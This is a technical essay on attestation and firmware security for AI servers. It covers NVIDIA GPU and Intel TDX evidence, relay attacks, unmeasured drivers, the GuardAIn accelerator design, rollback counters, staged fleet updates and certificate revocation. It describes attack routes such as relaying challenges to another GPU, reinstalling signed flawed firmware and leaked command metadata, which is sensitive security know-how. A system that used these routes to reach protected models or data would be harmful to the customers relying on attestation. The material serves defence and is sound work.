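The GPU derives its attestation key much as DICE would. Its permanent boot code loads the first changeable firmware and measures certain security fuses, and the key depends on these measurements. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the report.

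NVIDIA publishes the reference values through a service that anyone can query, and an IETF wiki page shows how. The catalogue covers GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. The entry for one version of the ConnectX-7 network card contains a configuration number and the four SHA-512 hashes to expect from the card, but it doesn't show what the hashed code does. The certificate for the key that signs such entries is valid until the end of 2039.

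NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the claims in the final verdict. These are the main ones, with the problem that each is there to catch:

| Claim | Problem it should catch |
|---|---|
| The nonce in the report matches | An old report, sent again |
| The report's signature is valid | A report that someone altered on the way |
| The certificate chain is valid | A device that NVIDIA never certified, or no longer does |
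| The signatures on the reference values are valid | A forged list of approved values |
| The measurements match | Altered or unlisted firmware |
| Secure boot is on | A GPU that may accept unsigned firmware |
| Debugging is off | A GPU whose debugging tools could expose its contents |

There is also a single overall result, true or false. A relying party that reads only this result adopts NVIDIA's policy. It can be stricter by checking the separate claims, which include the driver and firmware version numbers. For example, it can refuse any driver older than a certain release.

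### The driver that the GPU does not measure

The name "driver measurements" misleads people. According to the answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A developer in the thread reports that the GPU's check still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver.

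This gap is serious because the driver also holds the keys that protect its traffic with the GPU. The driver and the GPU derive all of these keys from a master secret they share after an SPDM handshake. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys, of which six protect exchanges with the GPU's control processor, six protect exchanges with its security processor, and 32 belong to the engines that copy data in and out. A malicious driver could give these keys to the host while a genuine GPU with approved firmware continued to produce valid reports.

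*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the security firm CENSUS, reaches the same conclusion about the driver. It proposes that CPU-side attestation cover the driver, for instance by measuring the virtual machine's file system.

### Evidence from the processor

The CPU protects a confidential virtual machine, using a technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Both are meant to keep out the host's operator and devices such as DPUs, which cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory directly. The route Eclypsium used to alter a model's answers should therefore not work against a model inside such a machine, if the CPU's protection holds.

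In TDX, the evidence is a signed statement called a quote. It contains a measurement of Intel's own TDX software, a measurement of the firmware that started the virtual machine, and four registers that later software can extend in the same way as a TPM's. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. Because the virtual machine cannot sign a quote itself, it obtains a local report from the CPU, and a separate Intel program outside the virtual machine turns that report into a quote that a remote party can verify.

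A quote does not cover the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that the host decides which GPU to attach to the virtual machine, and that the virtual machine has to obtain evidence from that GPU before relying on it. Otherwise, an approved virtual machine could send a customer's data to a GPU with debugging switched on.

A server with eight GPUs therefore has to supply at least nine pieces of evidence. RATS calls such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the others and passes it on. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router, whose main slot collects evidence from the other slots. In an AI server, the confidential virtual machine is the natural lead attester. The verifier should also check that the eight GPU identities are different, because one good GPU could produce eight reports that are each valid on their own.

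### Stopping another GPU from answering

A nonce lets the customer reject old reports, but not fresh reports from the wrong machine. A dishonest operator could attach an unprotected GPU to the customer's virtual machine, forward every challenge to a genuine H100 in another building and return its answers. The nonce, the signature and the measurements would all be correct. Security researchers call this a relay attack. The defence is to tie the pieces of evidence to each other and to the connection the customer will use.

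CENSUS did this by hand on Google's cloud, where Intel's combined service for CPU and GPU evidence did not work at the time. The client sent a nonce, and the virtual machine created a new key pair and a certificate for that key pair. The virtual machine then put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the free field of its TDX quote. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the other end presented the same certificate, and requested the GPU's evidence. It later uploaded its workload to the same server. An impostor elsewhere could copy the quote but could not complete the connection, because it would lack the certificate's private key.

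*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the quote's free field contains the GPU's evidence, so that one signature covers both the quote and the evidence. A whole GPU report is much longer than the field's 64 bytes, so the field would presumably have to hold a hash of the report instead.

Both arrangements depend on the software in the virtual machine, because the CPU signs whatever that software puts in the field, even a GPU report from another building. The verifier therefore has to check the virtual machine's measurements as well as the signature, and the approved software has to collect evidence from the GPU it will use. The SPDM session can help tie the evidence to that GPU. If the driver negotiates the session keys with the same device that signed the report, an unprotected GPU in between cannot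 decrypt the weights, and the genuine GPU can pass the check only if it also does the work.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) ties evidence to one machine using a secret key derived from the hardware. Two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same key. One encrypts the verifier's nonce with it, and the other has to decrypt the nonce. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

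*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation for confidential virtual machines certifies what code runs but not where it runs. Location matters because makers of this hardware exclude active physical tampering from the attacks they promise to resist, and someone with a genuine server at home has plenty of time to tamper with it. The paper proposes binding the virtual machine's evidence to evidence from a TPM in the same chassis, to show that the server is in a known data centre. The decentralised system mentioned above instead requires later requests to come from the same network address. That is easier to set up, but an address is weaker evidence of location because whoever runs the network decides where its traffic goes.

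### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper protects this traffic poorly. On the machine that Gu and colleagues tested, a confidential virtual machine could use only one of the eight H100s. They cite an NVIDIA presentation according to which Hopper would leave NVLink data unencrypted even if a confidential virtual machine could use several GPUs. An attacker who could tap the links or switches between GPUs might then read or alter the data.

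Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts both NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which connects the CPU to a GPU. The verifier checks a TDX quote together with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence passes.

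Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to also add a feature called Trusted I/O. A Hopper GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so software has to encrypt all data and copy it through a shared buffer. With Trusted I/O, the CPU's security software obtains the GPU's identity and measurements over SPDM and passes them to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts them, the GPU can access the virtual machine's private memory directly. The hardware then enforces this check, which is better than relying on software to do it. Trusted I/O also needs support from the CPU, so buying a Blackwell GPU does not guarantee it.

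None of these studies tests Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A buyer should ask NVIDIA which links Rubin encrypts and what its attestation report measures, rather than assume that the strengths or weaknesses found in Hopper carry over.

### Looking inside a closed system

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University investigated how Hopper's protection works because NVIDIA had published so little about it. The firmware is closed, so they could not watch the GPU's internal processors directly. They added logging code to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, substituted a modified encryption library to observe the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

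It remained unclear which of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk described one and the patents described another. The researchers note that both lie inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't matter for security. However, it shows how little a customer can confirm independently. The researchers also could not determine how NVIDIA updates the firmware of the processor named in the patents.

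Their experiments tested the boundary from the position of a hostile host. In one, the researchers read the 16-megabyte window through which the host can see the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and all but 1,042 of the rest returned error codes. This is good evidence that the boundary works, but the researchers still asked NVIDIA to explain the 1,042 exceptions because no public document describes what those registers do.

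Other experiments found that some information about the GPU's work leaks. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers readable in shared memory. A table in that memory lists the addresses of all the commands, and its first entry is the table's own address. A host can therefore find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with that page's own address, and can then infer the type of some commands from their headers. The team also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor and found that large ones took noticeably longer, which might let an observer infer something about the work in progress.

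These leaks expose metadata and timing, and the researchers did not use them to recover weights or prompts in their experiments. They still recommended encrypting the headers and evening out the timing, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

CENSUS tested the same kind of system from a customer's position, renting early-access machines with Intel CPUs and H100s from Google and trying to verify as much as possible. Some checks succeeded. The engineers rebuilt Intel's quote-signing program from source and got the same hash as Intel's version. They also predicted the exact value of one of the virtual machine's registers.

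The customer had to take other parts on trust. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX software and confirm its measurement, so the customer could compare the hash with a published one but could not connect it to source code. Google offered a way to verify the firmware that starts the virtual machine, but did not provide its source code. The GPU firmware is closed as well, so a customer can confirm that the three companies' software is what they say it is, but cannot find out what much of it does.

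Reliance on vendor services is a separate problem. Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's quotes. CENSUS points out that Intel could therefore sign a tampered quote, and customers would see a valid certificate chain. CENSUS reasonably considers this unlikely, since Intel would be destroying its own product. Honest mistakes seem more likely. Intel's verification service returns a signed verdict, and a customer who doesn't compare that verdict with the original quote is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during testing that showed this risk was real, and reported it to Intel.

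Some of CENSUS's complaints may be out of date, because it tested a preview in April 2025. For example, CENSUS could not divide a GPU between several virtual machines, and a newer driver crashed the system. The dependence on Intel and NVIDIA is more lasting, because they make the chips and hold the keys.

### GuardAIn: an accelerator that trusts no processor

The obvious way to shorten the list of trusted parties is to remove the CPU, as Dhar, Thorens and colleagues propose in *GUARDAIN*. In their design, the only trusted hardware is the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI. The host's CPU, operating system and driver can all be hostile. Most of the team worked at Huawei, and they built a prototype by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A NPU.

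The model provider and the customer each agree on a separate secret key with the NPU, which reports its signed firmware version during the exchange. They encrypt the model and the data before sending them to the host, so the host handles only encrypted files. When the host orders the NPU to run the model, the NPU removes the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting anything. It encrypts the results with the customer's key before restoring the host's access.

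Encryption alone would not be enough, because the host still gives the NPU its list of tasks. A hostile host could add a task that copies the weights into the customer's results. GuardAIn prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs), short tags that only someone with the right secret key can compute. For a model that consists of three small programs, the tags are:

t[i] = MAC(model key, program[i])

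T = MAC(model key, t[1] || t[2] || t[3])

P1 = MAC(customer key, program addresses)

P2 = MAC(customer key, T)

The model provider computes T and sends it to the customer. The host reports the memory addresses where it has put the programs, and the customer computes P1 and P2. After locking the host out, the NPU reads the addresses from the actual task list and recomputes P1. It then decrypts the programs and recomputes P2. If the host has added, removed or reordered a task, the addresses no longer match and the NPU stops.

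The customer's tags cover the programs and their addresses but not the weights. The model provider's key protects the weights separately, so the customer still has to trust that the provider supplied the right ones.

Dhar and colleagues found that a pass through an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 0.028% longer, and one through a much smaller model took 0.91% longer. A model's first run is slower because the NPU has to decrypt the whole model. These are the designers' own figures for one type of chip, and they do not include a direct comparison with NVIDIA's system.

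With GuardAIn, only one customer can use an NPU at a time, and the host can see the model's structure, though not its weights. The threat model excludes side channels. The host also cannot read the prompt, so a service that filters requests or looks up documents has to do so elsewhere, such as in the customer's browser. A confidential virtual machine gives that software a protected place to run, which is a good reason to accept having to trust the CPU. GuardAIn seems better suited to a service that only runs a model. In either design, the customer has to trust the accelerator's maker and its firmware.

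### What a passed check proves

When a combined check passes, the customer knows that devices with keys certified by NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD signed a set of measurements after the verifier sent its nonce. The customer also knows that those measurements matched approved values and, if the policy covered settings, that secure boot was on and debugging was off. These conclusions assume that the signing keys never left the chips, since an attacker with a stolen key could forge the evidence.

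Like any hash comparison, this check can pass when the approved code has flaws. An H100 running the firmware that Gu and colleagues examined would presumably have passed even though the host could read its command headers.

The check also does not rule out later changes in memory, and repeating it helps only in part. Machines in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* submit new evidence roughly every 72 minutes, which would expose a restart with different firmware or a GPU that had left confidential mode. But a compromised program would still pass each time if its original hash remained on record.

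According to Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, attestation covers a particular model version only if the operator has the model file measured, and not all deployments do this. He tested the idea with a software imitation of a TPM, using one register for a stand-in model hash and combining the nonce with a hash of the output before signing. A different model hash produced a mismatch, an old signed statement failed the nonce check, and a signed statement no longer verified when he substituted a different output. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but it offers no evidence about the security of real hardware, because the TPM was an imitation and the hash did not come from a real model.

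Such a record would link one answer to one measured machine, but an auditor might be unable to reproduce the answer. Models often generate words partly at random, and parallel arithmetic can give slightly different results between runs. Sokolov notes that an exact repeat would require identical numerical software and a record of the settings and the random number generator's state.

A matching hash identifies the model, but only testing can show whether it behaves well. If the testers publish the hash of the file they examined, attestation can help the customer confirm that the server loaded the same file.

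## Updating firmware and blocking a return to flawed versions

Firmware that passes every check may later turn out to have a serious flaw. The maker then signs a corrected version, and the operator must install it on every machine without locking out healthy ones or leaving attackers able to reinstall the old version.

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, released as a draft in 2017 and in final form in 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. The draft covers protection as well as detection and recovery, which are two of the jobs of a root of trust. Protection means keeping firmware and critical data intact, for example by checking the source of every update. Critical data means settings that a device needs to start and stay secure, such as the order in which a server tries its disks. Recovery here doesn't cover a customer's files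 or a model's weights.

NIST includes detection and recovery because protection sometimes fails, and some devices are too simple to have much of it. A machine counts as "resilient" only if all the devices it needs to start and run meet the guidelines for protection, detection and recovery. An AI server whose BMC accepts unsigned firmware therefore does not qualify, however good its GPUs are.

### One update from signing to restart

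Designs differ in the details, but a careful update goes roughly like this:

1. The maker writes a security version number into the firmware's header and signs the image. This number rises only when a release fixes a security flaw.
2. The operator sends the image to the server, often through the BMC.
3. The receiving device checks the signature, and checks that the security version number is not below a minimum it has stored.
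4. The device writes the image to a spare slot in its flash memory and leaves the running firmware alone.
5. The machine restarts. The boot ROM repeats the checks and starts the new firmware.
6. The root of trust records the new firmware's measurement, which differs from the old one.
7. The operator tests the machine and confirms the update, and the new firmware becomes the normal choice.
8. If the new firmware fails to start, the device goes back to the other slot.

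The BMC in the second step can be untrustworthy because, as NIST notes, a device that only passes updates along needs no trust if each receiver verifies its own. The check at restart is needed because an attacker could rewrite the flash memory after the first check. CHIPS Alliance lists one such attack, putting an older version on the boot storage, among the attacks on Caliptra.

The spare slot also protects against accidents. If a device had only one slot, a power cut while writing an update would leave it with an incomplete program. NIST requires the component that verifies updates to be working or recoverable after the next restart, even if the power fails while that component is being updated.

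New code also has to handle the settings that the old code wrote. It can stay compatible with them, convert them or reset them to defaults. Resetting is the easiest option but may be the least safe. For example, a BlueField DPU that had been set not to trust its host would trust it again after a return to factory settings.

A single spare slot can hold either the previous version, in case the new release is bad, or a second copy of the current one, in case the flash memory gets damaged. NVIDIA's *Jetson Xavier NX / AGX Xavier / TX2 Update and Redundancy*, a guide to small embedded boards, treats the second copy as a separate feature that is off by default. For servers, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells the operator to confirm that a "background copy" has finished before cycling the power. NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* says this copy goes to a backup partition. If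 it is a copy of the new firmware, as the order of the steps suggests, both places hold the new release before it has ever run, so an operator would need to keep the previous package elsewhere.

Recovery can be automatic or wait for an administrator. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits thousands of machines at once, while manual recovery gives the administrator time to study what happened. NIST advises keeping a copy of the attacked firmware where practical, because restoring a clean image can destroy the evidence. The recovery image also needs updating, because NIST warns of a cycle in which a machine restores the version that the attacker exploited and is compromised the same way again.

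### Versions 7 and 8

Suppose a maker has signed two firmware releases, with security version numbers 7 and 8. Version 7 has a bug that lets an intruder take over the device, and version 8 fixes it. Version 7's signature remains valid, so an intruder with administrator rights on a server can install a genuine copy as an ordinary update and exploit the bug. The maker could revoke the signing key, but that would also affect every other release signed with it.

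The stored minimum closes this gap. The device accepts firmware only if the signature is valid and the number is at least the minimum:

| Stored minimum | Firmware offered | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Version 7 | Valid | Runs, with the bug |
| 7 | Version 8 | Valid | Runs |
| 8 | Version 7 | Valid | Refused |
| 8 | Version 8 | Valid | Runs |

An intruder cannot relabel version 7 as version 8, because the security version number is inside the signed part of the file. Makers keep this number separate from the ordinary release number so that operators can still reverse minor updates. For example, a release that only corrects a fan setting would keep security version number 8, and the operator could switch freely between it and the earlier release with the same number.

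Now suppose that version 8 crashes about once a week under heavy load. If the minimum is still 7, the operator can reinstall version 7. This makes the machine stable again but brings back a known security hole, which the operator may be able to cover for a while by restricting the management network. If the device has already raised its minimum to 8, the boot ROM will refuse version 7, even if a copy is still in the spare slot. The machine then also has no usable backup if its only copy of version 8 gets damaged. The operator has to put up with the crashes or switch the machine off until the maker signs another release numbered 8 or higher.

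The minimum should therefore go up last, after version 8 has run for some time under real work and the spare slot holds an acceptable image. Until then, an intruder can still go back to version 7, but a verifier can reduce that risk. The certificate that Caliptra's ROM issues for the first changeable code contains both the firmware's number and the number in the fuses, so a customer can require firmware numbered 8 while the fuses still allow 7. A machine that someone has rolled back would start but fail the customer's check. If version 8 proves bad, the customer can quickly drop this requirement, whereas nobody can undo a change to the fuses.

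NIST describes another compromise, in which a device allows a rollback only when someone physically present authorises it. A remote console doesn't count, since malware could imitate it. This suits a laptop or a single server better than a data centre with thousands of machines, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest technician.

### Fuses or a rewritable counter

The device can store the minimum version number in fuses, which are the safest place against a remote attacker because nobody can restore a blown fuse. For the same reason, a fuse counter can't use ordinary binary numbers. Seven is 0111 and eight is 1000, so going from seven to eight would mean restoring three blown fuses. Instead, the device can blow one more fuse each time the minimum rises and count the blown ones, so the number of fuses limits how many times the minimum can rise.

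CHIPS Alliance requires each of Caliptra's rollback counters to reach at least 64 and expects makers to increase them sparingly. At four increases a year, 64 steps last 16 years, but at one a month they last five years and four months, which is uncomfortably short for a data-centre chip. Each separately signed boot stage has its own counter, so fixes to one stage do not use up another's steps.

A rewritable counter can be as large as the designer likes, and an authorised party could lower it after a bad release, but it needs protection against anyone else lowering it. A cryptographic tag on the stored number is not enough, because an attacker could copy the memory while it holds a 7 and write the copy back, with its still-valid tag, after the number has changed to 8. The counter has to be inside a component that rejects such replays, for example a security chip that lowers the number only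 on a freshly signed command. The rollback protection then depends on that chip's own firmware.

An attacker could also misuse either kind of counter. MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, warns that an attacker who can falsely raise the stored value could make a device inoperable. With fuses, the damage would be permanent. If the attacker raised a 64-step counter to its maximum, the maker could get the device working again by signing firmware numbered 64, but the counter could never block another flawed release. MITRE advises designers to consider carefully whether they want rollback protection. It seems worth having on chips that guard other people's models and data, as long as only verified code can access the counter.

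Makers can set a fuse to turn off Caliptra's rollback check if they would rather handle rollback protection in a separate security chip on the board. Caliptra includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier can see whether the check is off.

### NVIDIA's Hopper rule

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which GPUs, GPU firmware, drivers and confidential computing modes work together. It also notes that NVIDIA does not support a rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use HGX Hopper, the boards that carry H100 and similar GPUs, for confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later.

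An operator might want to go back to an older version because a new release can have faults. With version 1.6.0, for example, a GPU or one of the switches between GPUs was more likely to drop off the server's internal connection when the power cycled, and the operator had to reboot to get it back. NVIDIA (2025) reports that version 1.7.0 fixed this fault. NVIDIA also requires at least version 1.8.0 for confidential computing on the H100 and H200. An operator who wanted that feature with the August 2025 software therefore had to install 1.8.0, and then had no supported way back to 1.7.1, even if 1.7.1 had worked well.

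NVIDIA doesn't give a reason for the rule or explain what enforces it. A stored minimum version is a fair guess, because the manual for another NVIDIA product, a controller for network switches, lists a command that displays the "minimum security version" for firmware. But "not supported" might only mean that the company hasn't tested the older combination and won't help anyone who tries it. An operator planning an upgrade should assume it can't be reversed, because trying to reverse it could leave a working GPU board unusable.

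The matrix also shows how easily compatibility notes go out of date. Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. For this mode, the matrix recommends firmware 1.7.0 to avoid the fault in 1.6.0, but the August 2025 release notes require at least 1.8.0. Someone who followed only the matrix would choose firmware that the newer software does not support.

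Downgrade policies differ between products. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out downgrades to versions before 40.45.1020, while NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing a downgrade. AMD (2025) describes a tool that can update the firmware on its MI200 accelerators or roll it back to a chosen version. A device that allows downgrades can still store a minimum version and reject anything older. Before buying, an operator should ask what the minimum is, how it rises and who can raise it.

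### Healthy machines that fail the check

An updated machine fails attestation if the verifier doesn't have the new reference values yet. A key broker releases the model's decryption key only to a machine whose attestation satisfies the broker's policy, so it withholds the key and an expensive server sits idle.

Data that a machine has sealed to its own measurements can become unreachable in the same way. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a processor that starts with version A of its microcode (low-level code inside the processor), then updates to B and to C without restarting. Caliptra records the whole sequence, and a key that protects stored secrets depends on that record. After the next restart, the processor loads C directly, which changes the record and therefore the key, even though the microcode is the same as before the restart.

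With the toy hash used earlier for the TPM register, if A, B and C have the digests 12, 34 and 56, loading them in turn leaves 72, while loading C alone leaves 56. A restart straight into C therefore changes the key. Before the restart, Caliptra can calculate which public key will apply, and the machine can reseal its secrets to that key. The prediction fails if Caliptra's own firmware will change at the restart, because one version cannot compute another version's secrets. In that case, the operator has to update Caliptra first and then make the prediction.

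Secure boot can also reject genuine code. From firmware version 40.47.1026, ConnectX network cards carry start-up code that relies on a newer Microsoft certificate, because the older one is about to expire. The server's firmware must recognise the new certificate before it will run that code, so if an operator updates the card first, the server may block it.

### A safe order for a fleet

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the controls that each type of change needs. For new firmware or a new driver, the operator should check the combination against the support matrix and update the reference values before the key broker releases production keys. For a new virtual machine image, the operator should capture the new measurements, get the policy change approved, and keep the old values in case of a rollback. For a change to the verifier or the key broker, the operator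 should test that good machines pass and bad ones fail.

The table doesn't mention batches or a date for withdrawing old values, but a workable order follows from it:

1. Install the new firmware on a few test machines with the intended driver, run realistic work on them, and record the measurements.
2. Compare the measurements with the maker's published values, and add them to the policy beside the old ones.
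3. Confirm that an updated machine and an old one both receive keys, and that a machine with unapproved firmware does not.
4. Update the fleet in batches, small ones first, and pause after each to look for faults.
5. Once every machine has moved and the new release has proved stable, take the old values off the accepted list.
6. Raise the stored minimum on the machines.

The operator accepts both the old and new values during the update so that machines keep access to their keys. If the operator updated machines before adding the new values, each batch would lose that access when it restarted. Withdrawing the old values at the start would lock out every machine still waiting for its update. The operator withdraws the old values before raising the minimum version because an administrator can restore a list entry in a minute but may never be able to lower the minimum.

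While the verifier accepts both versions, an intruder can keep a machine on the flawed version, or roll an updated one back, and still pass. A three-week rollout leaves machines exposed in this way for three weeks. NVIDIA's advice to preserve rollback values would prolong this exposure if "preserve" means leaving them on the accepted list. For a security fix, it would be better to archive them, so that restoring them takes a deliberate decision by someone authorized to make it.

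The order of updates within each machine also matters. For the switch trays in its GB200 racks, NVIDIA updates the BMC and its security chip first, then the small programmable logic chips, the boot firmware and finally the switch's operating system. The measurements may change at more than one of these stages. A verifier that checks a machine partway through could receive a combination of measurements that nobody has approved, so it is sensible to keep customers' work off the machine until the sequence has finished.

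### Patching in the middle of a training run

Staged updates suit servers that answer users' questions, because others can usually take over a server's traffic while it restarts. Training servers are harder to update this way, because hundreds or thousands of them may work in step on one model, and stopping any of them can stop the whole job.

The updates are fairly quick. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.4* lists about 93 minutes for the half of the server with the CPUs if the operator updates its components one after another, or 36 minutes in parallel. The half with the GPUs takes 12.5 minutes. Version 26.03.2 of the guide lists similar times, with 12 minutes for the GPU half and almost 25 for the BMC alone.

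With the parallel method, a complete update takes 48.5 minutes, or less than 0.06% of a 60-day run. If 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each stood idle for that long, the operator would lose about 6,500 GPU-hours. Saving the model's state, restarting and repeating any work since the last save would add to that. One planned stop therefore seems acceptable, and the bigger worry seems to be that a new release will make some machines unstable. An operator can reduce that risk by testing the release on spare servers while the run continues, then updating all the others during a single stop. Updating the servers in batches would interrupt the run once per batch.

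Some runs have to stop anyway, and users could update firmware during that pause. In Protected PCIe mode, the encryption between CPU and GPU uses up a supply of one-time values, and when these run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. This mode cannot change its keys during operation, so users have to shut down the confidential virtual machine and start it again. NVIDIA recommends restarting before the values run out.

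How long a fix can wait depends on who can reach the flaw. A bug that only a hostile tenant can exploit is urgent on rented machines, but it can probably wait for the next planned stop on a cluster that one company uses for its own training, behind a closed management network. Some releases hardly matter to a run. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists no fixes for the GPU half of the server, so an operator in the middle of a run would lose nothing on that half by waiting.

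Engineers would prefer to update firmware without stopping the chip, and Caliptra can replace its own main firmware this way, in what CHIPS Alliance calls a "hitless" update. Because the chip does not restart, an intruder who exploited a flawed version B might have tampered with something that survives the update to version C. Caliptra therefore keeps two records, one of the firmware running now and one of everything that has run since the last cold start. Version B cannot erase its entry from the second record, which works like a TPM register. A verifier can replay the log against that record and reject any device that has run B since power-on.

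Caliptra does not use hitless updates to replace its first changeable stage, so fixing a flaw there still requires a restart. The feature also applies to Caliptra's own firmware, while the update instructions for NVIDIA's servers end with a power cycle. A firmware fix for the GPUs that do most of today's training therefore still requires stopping the job.

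## Revoking keys, certificates and firmware versions

Installing new firmware does not revoke trust in the old version or in the keys and certificates used to authenticate it. Someone has to revoke that trust separately, and the revocation takes effect only when it reaches the person or software doing the checks. That could be a verifier in another country, or a server's boot firmware that last received a list of banned programs a year ago.

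### Expiry, rotation, revocation and deletion

A certificate expires on the date its issuer wrote into it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Rotation replaces one key with another on a planned schedule, usually with an overlap during which checkers accept both. Revocation withdraws trust before it was due to end, for instance because a thief has copied a key. Deletion removes a key or certificate from one place. A maker that deletes its private signing key can no longer sign with it, but its earlier signatures stay valid, so deletion alone does not block flawed firmware it has already signed.

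Certificate expiry does little to retire GPUs. In Intel's (2026) sample verdict for a server with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, the certificates behind the GPUs' evidence expire on 31 December 9999. If one of those GPUs leaked its key, revocation would be the only remedy. But the certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in October and December 2027. An operator who never changed the driver could therefore start failing the check then, without any flaw or attack, unless NVIDIA had renewed the signed files.

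### Revocation lists and status queries

A certificate revocation list is a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that an issuer has revoked. A verifier downloads the whole list, checks it for the certificate's serial number and keeps it until the next list is due. The verifier can work offline until then, but the list grows as the issuer revokes more certificates, and it can be days out of date.

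The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier check a single certificate instead of using a revocation list. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number to a server called a responder, which returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, not that the firmware is safe. According to Nexus, which makes certificate software, "unknown" means that the responder cannot determine the status, for example because it does not recognise the issuer or has no revocation data from it.

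An OCSP answer can be hours old, because a responder may sign answers in advance and verifiers can cache and reuse them. The answer normally states when the status was known to be correct and when newer information will be available. A verifier that wants a fresh answer can put a nonce in its request, as it does when it requests attestation from a GPU.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for its OCSP service includes a sample response produced on 11 September 2024, with the next update due exactly 24 hours later. The sample request has no nonce, and the command that sends it skips checking the response's signature. That is fine for a demonstration, but a verifier that skipped this check would accept a forged "good" status from anyone who could intercept the connection.

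The responder has its own certificate, valid for three years, with a marker that means verifiers should not check whether it has been revoked. Without the marker, every status check would require another one. But because verifiers skip this check, anyone who stole the responder's key could sign "good" for revoked certificates until the responder's certificate expired.

### What NVIDIA's verifier reports

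NVIDIA's *Releases* dates the OCSP service to July 2023. From the start it covered the certificates of H100 GPUs and those that protect the reference values for drivers and GPU firmware. In August 2024 NVIDIA extended it to the switches that connect GPUs.

NVIDIA can therefore revoke either a device or a version. If it revokes a GPU's certificate, that GPU fails the check whatever it runs. If it revokes the certificate on a file of reference values, every machine running the driver or firmware version covered by that file fails. The machine can still start the withdrawn version, since its fuses haven't changed, but a verifier that checks revocation status with NVIDIA will reject it even if the operator hasn't edited a policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to stop using the affected device or software and get a replacement if the GPU's certificate is revoked, and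 to switch to an unrevoked version if the reference file's certificate is revoked.

| Result of the query | What it means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Good | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate | Continue with the other checks |
| Revoked | NVIDIA has withdrawn the device or version | Replace the device or change the version |
| Revoked, on hold | NVIDIA has suspended the certificate and may restore it | Wait, change the version or accept the risk |
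| Unknown | The responder has no status for the certificate | Refuse, and find out why |
| No answer | The query failed | Try again |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, and so are expiry and revocation. Version 2 of NVIDIA's claims format has one true-or-false value for a whole set of certificate checks, so an expired certificate and a revoked one look the same. Version 3 separately reports the expiry date, the OCSP status, any reason for revocation, whether the responder's signature was valid and whether its nonce matched. This detail is useful during an outage, when the operator has to decide quickly whether to retry a query or replace a driver on a thousand machines.

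An issuer can revoke a certificate temporarily by putting it on hold. This is useful during an investigation because ordinary revocation is permanent. If NVIDIA suspected a problem with a driver, it could put the certificate for the driver's reference values on hold, then restore it or revoke it permanently. The verifier adds a warning to its claims when it finds a certificate on hold. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix also has a column for the status of reference values, so an operator can check a combination before installing it.

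A certificate on hold stops attestation by default, but NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool lists an option that lets attestation continue. NVIDIA describes the option as applying to any certificate on hold, so an operator who set it to allow one driver might also let through a suspended GPU. Setting it for a single run and checking the claims by hand would be safer.

### Deny lists in boot firmware

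Boot firmware usually cannot query a server about each program it is about to start. The common form of secure boot on PCs and servers, UEFI Secure Boot, instead keeps its lists in the machine's own flash memory. (UEFI is the standard interface between boot firmware and an operating system.) Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy with four parts:

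- The platform key, which typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer, controls changes to the next layer.
- The key enrolment keys (KEKs), one of which is usually Microsoft's, authorise changes to both lists below.
- The allow list (DB) holds the certificates and signatures that the firmware accepts.
- The deny list (DBX) holds those that it refuses, even if the allow list covers them.

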